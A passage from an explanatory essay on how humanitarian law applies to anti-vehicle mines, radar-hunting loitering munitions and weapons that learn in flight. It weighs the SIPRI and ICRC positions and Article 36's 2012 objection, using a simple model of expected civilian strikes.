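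Self-destruction limits the active period and leaves less unexploded ordnance behind, but it is itself an explosion, so the commander has to make sure the munition will not be over a village when it self-destructs. A munition that returns home avoids this problem if it can land safely.

The army also cannot rely on the wording about placement that helped it with the scattered mines, because Amended Protocol II defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground, which excludes a munition in flight. The army has to justify the strike under the general rules on attacks. If it could use a similar munition whose operator confirms each radar before the strike, with about the same chance of success, the duty to minimise civilian harm would generally require it to do so.

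An army could therefore use this weapon lawfully for an hour or two over a well-mapped area with few or no civilians. Over a city, the commander would probably know too little about the possible targets and the people near them.

### If the weapon learns after activation

Suppose the radar-hunting munition also updates its target profile in flight, based on the signals it encounters. By the third hour, it might attack things it would have ignored at launch.

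The safeguards discussed so far all depend on the weapon staying the same while its surroundings change. Testers can estimate p for the version they tested, but not for a version that the weapon's learning produces later. Learning might well reduce the average error rate, but the commander would still not know which objects the munition was now likely to hit, and so could not keep it away from them.

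SIPRI concluded that compliance with humanitarian law requires that people can foresee a weapon's effects, limit them and trace them to those responsible. Learning in flight weakens all three abilities. The commander cannot foresee what the weapon will learn. Limits on time and area still reduce the harm it can do, but they do not determine what it will attack within them. Investigators may later struggle to establish why it attacked a particular building, or who should have known that it would.

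The ICRC considers that machine learning of this kind would likely make a weapon indiscriminate by nature, which means no army could lawfully use it anywhere. It takes a similar view of complex swarms, whose combined behavior may be predictable only as a range of probabilities.

Commanders also rely on probabilities when they estimate traffic on a mined road, but scouts can watch the road and correct the estimate. Nobody can observe in advance how a munition will behave after it has learned from signals it has not yet received.

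States have to review whether new weapons are lawful, and both the ICRC and Jensen think a weapon that changes needs a further review. This can work if the weapon learns between missions, because engineers can collect data from one flight, update the software, freeze it and test it before the next flight. Reviewers could not do this for a weapon that changes during an attack, because they would have to examine the new version before it strikes.

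Not all learning raises this problem. If the munition learns only to correct its course for the wind, its choice of targets stays the same. The ICRC asks for a new review when the changes affect how a weapon selects or engages targets.

A remote switch is a partial remedy. An operator who noticed the munition behaving strangely could stop it, but there might be no sign of a problem until it attacked. Jensen focuses on results, but even he says states may not use a weapon that cannot apply the rule of distinction. If states could not predict what this munition would attack, they could not show that it can apply that rule.

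### Article 36's objection

Article 36 argued in 2012 that the usual approach to anti-vehicle mines rests on a mistake. Its argument has roughly these steps:

1. Only two things can stop a victim-activated weapon from striking without distinction: a trigger that civilians cannot set off, or the absence of civilians.
2. Since such a trigger is hardly achievable, keeping civilians away is of paramount importance, both when an army deploys the weapon and afterwards.
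3. States in the CCW talks have nonetheless treated the absence of civilians as something to weigh case by case against military necessity.
4. The same reasoning would allow armed machines to move around striking vehicles at random, so long as their overall deployment had been judged "proportionate", with no person involved after deployment.

Suppose an armed machine patrolled the road for two days and fired at one vehicle in twenty, chosen at random. With the same traffic and warnings, the model again gives an expected 0.4 wrongful strikes. If that number made the scattered mines acceptable, it would make this machine acceptable too, but almost nobody would believe that it is.

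The best reply is that the law already tolerates foreseen harm to civilians. A pilot may bomb a bridge that an enemy column is crossing, knowing that a civilian car may be on it, if the expected harm is not excessive. Amended Protocol II takes the same approach to mines. Requiring civilians to be absent would be stricter than the rules for most other weapons.

The reply also addresses the random machine. Proportionality applies only to attacks that already satisfy the rule of distinction. An army that lets a machine pick vehicles at random is not directing its attack at a military objective, so the attack is unlawful regardless of how many deaths are expected.

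This shows that tolerating some civilian harm does not have to mean accepting random machines. But it does not fully defend the mine, because the harm a mine does to civilians may not be "incidental". The car on the bridge is next to the pilot's target. When a bus sets off a mine on an empty road, there is no tank nearby, and the weapon has struck only the bus. The army can call this harm incidental only by treating the whole minefield as one attack on the column. The owner of the random machine could try to describe its two-day patrol in the same way.

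The difference between the two weapons must be some real connection between the mine and the column. The random machine has none, since it is no more likely to hit a military vehicle than a civilian one. A pressure mine on a road can also be set off by any heavy vehicle, whoever is driving, so its connection to the column comes almost entirely from the commander's choice of place and time.

That connection can be strong at first and then disappear. In the example, about eight civilian vehicles get past the warnings in two days. If a column of 20 military vehicles arrives in that time, 71 per cent of the vehicles reaching the mines are military. If the mines stay active for a year and no other column comes, about 1,460 civilian vehicles reach them, and the military share falls to 1.4 per cent. By then, the mines' effects are close to those of the random machine, although the mines themselves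 have not changed.

The reply therefore works well for the fenced border, where almost any vehicle that gets through is likely to be military, and for a roadside mine whose sensors can actually pick out tanks. It works for the radar-hunting munition only if the search area is small and the commander knows what is in it. It works for the scattered mines only while the commander has strong reason to expect the column, which may be for a few hours.

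Article 36's standard is hard to apply literally, because fences and sensors are imperfect. If "absent" means that the commander has no reasonable expectation of civilians in the area while the weapon is active, the standard becomes usable and comes close to the ICRC's. It would still rule out most uses of pressure mines on open roads, even if their timers never failed.
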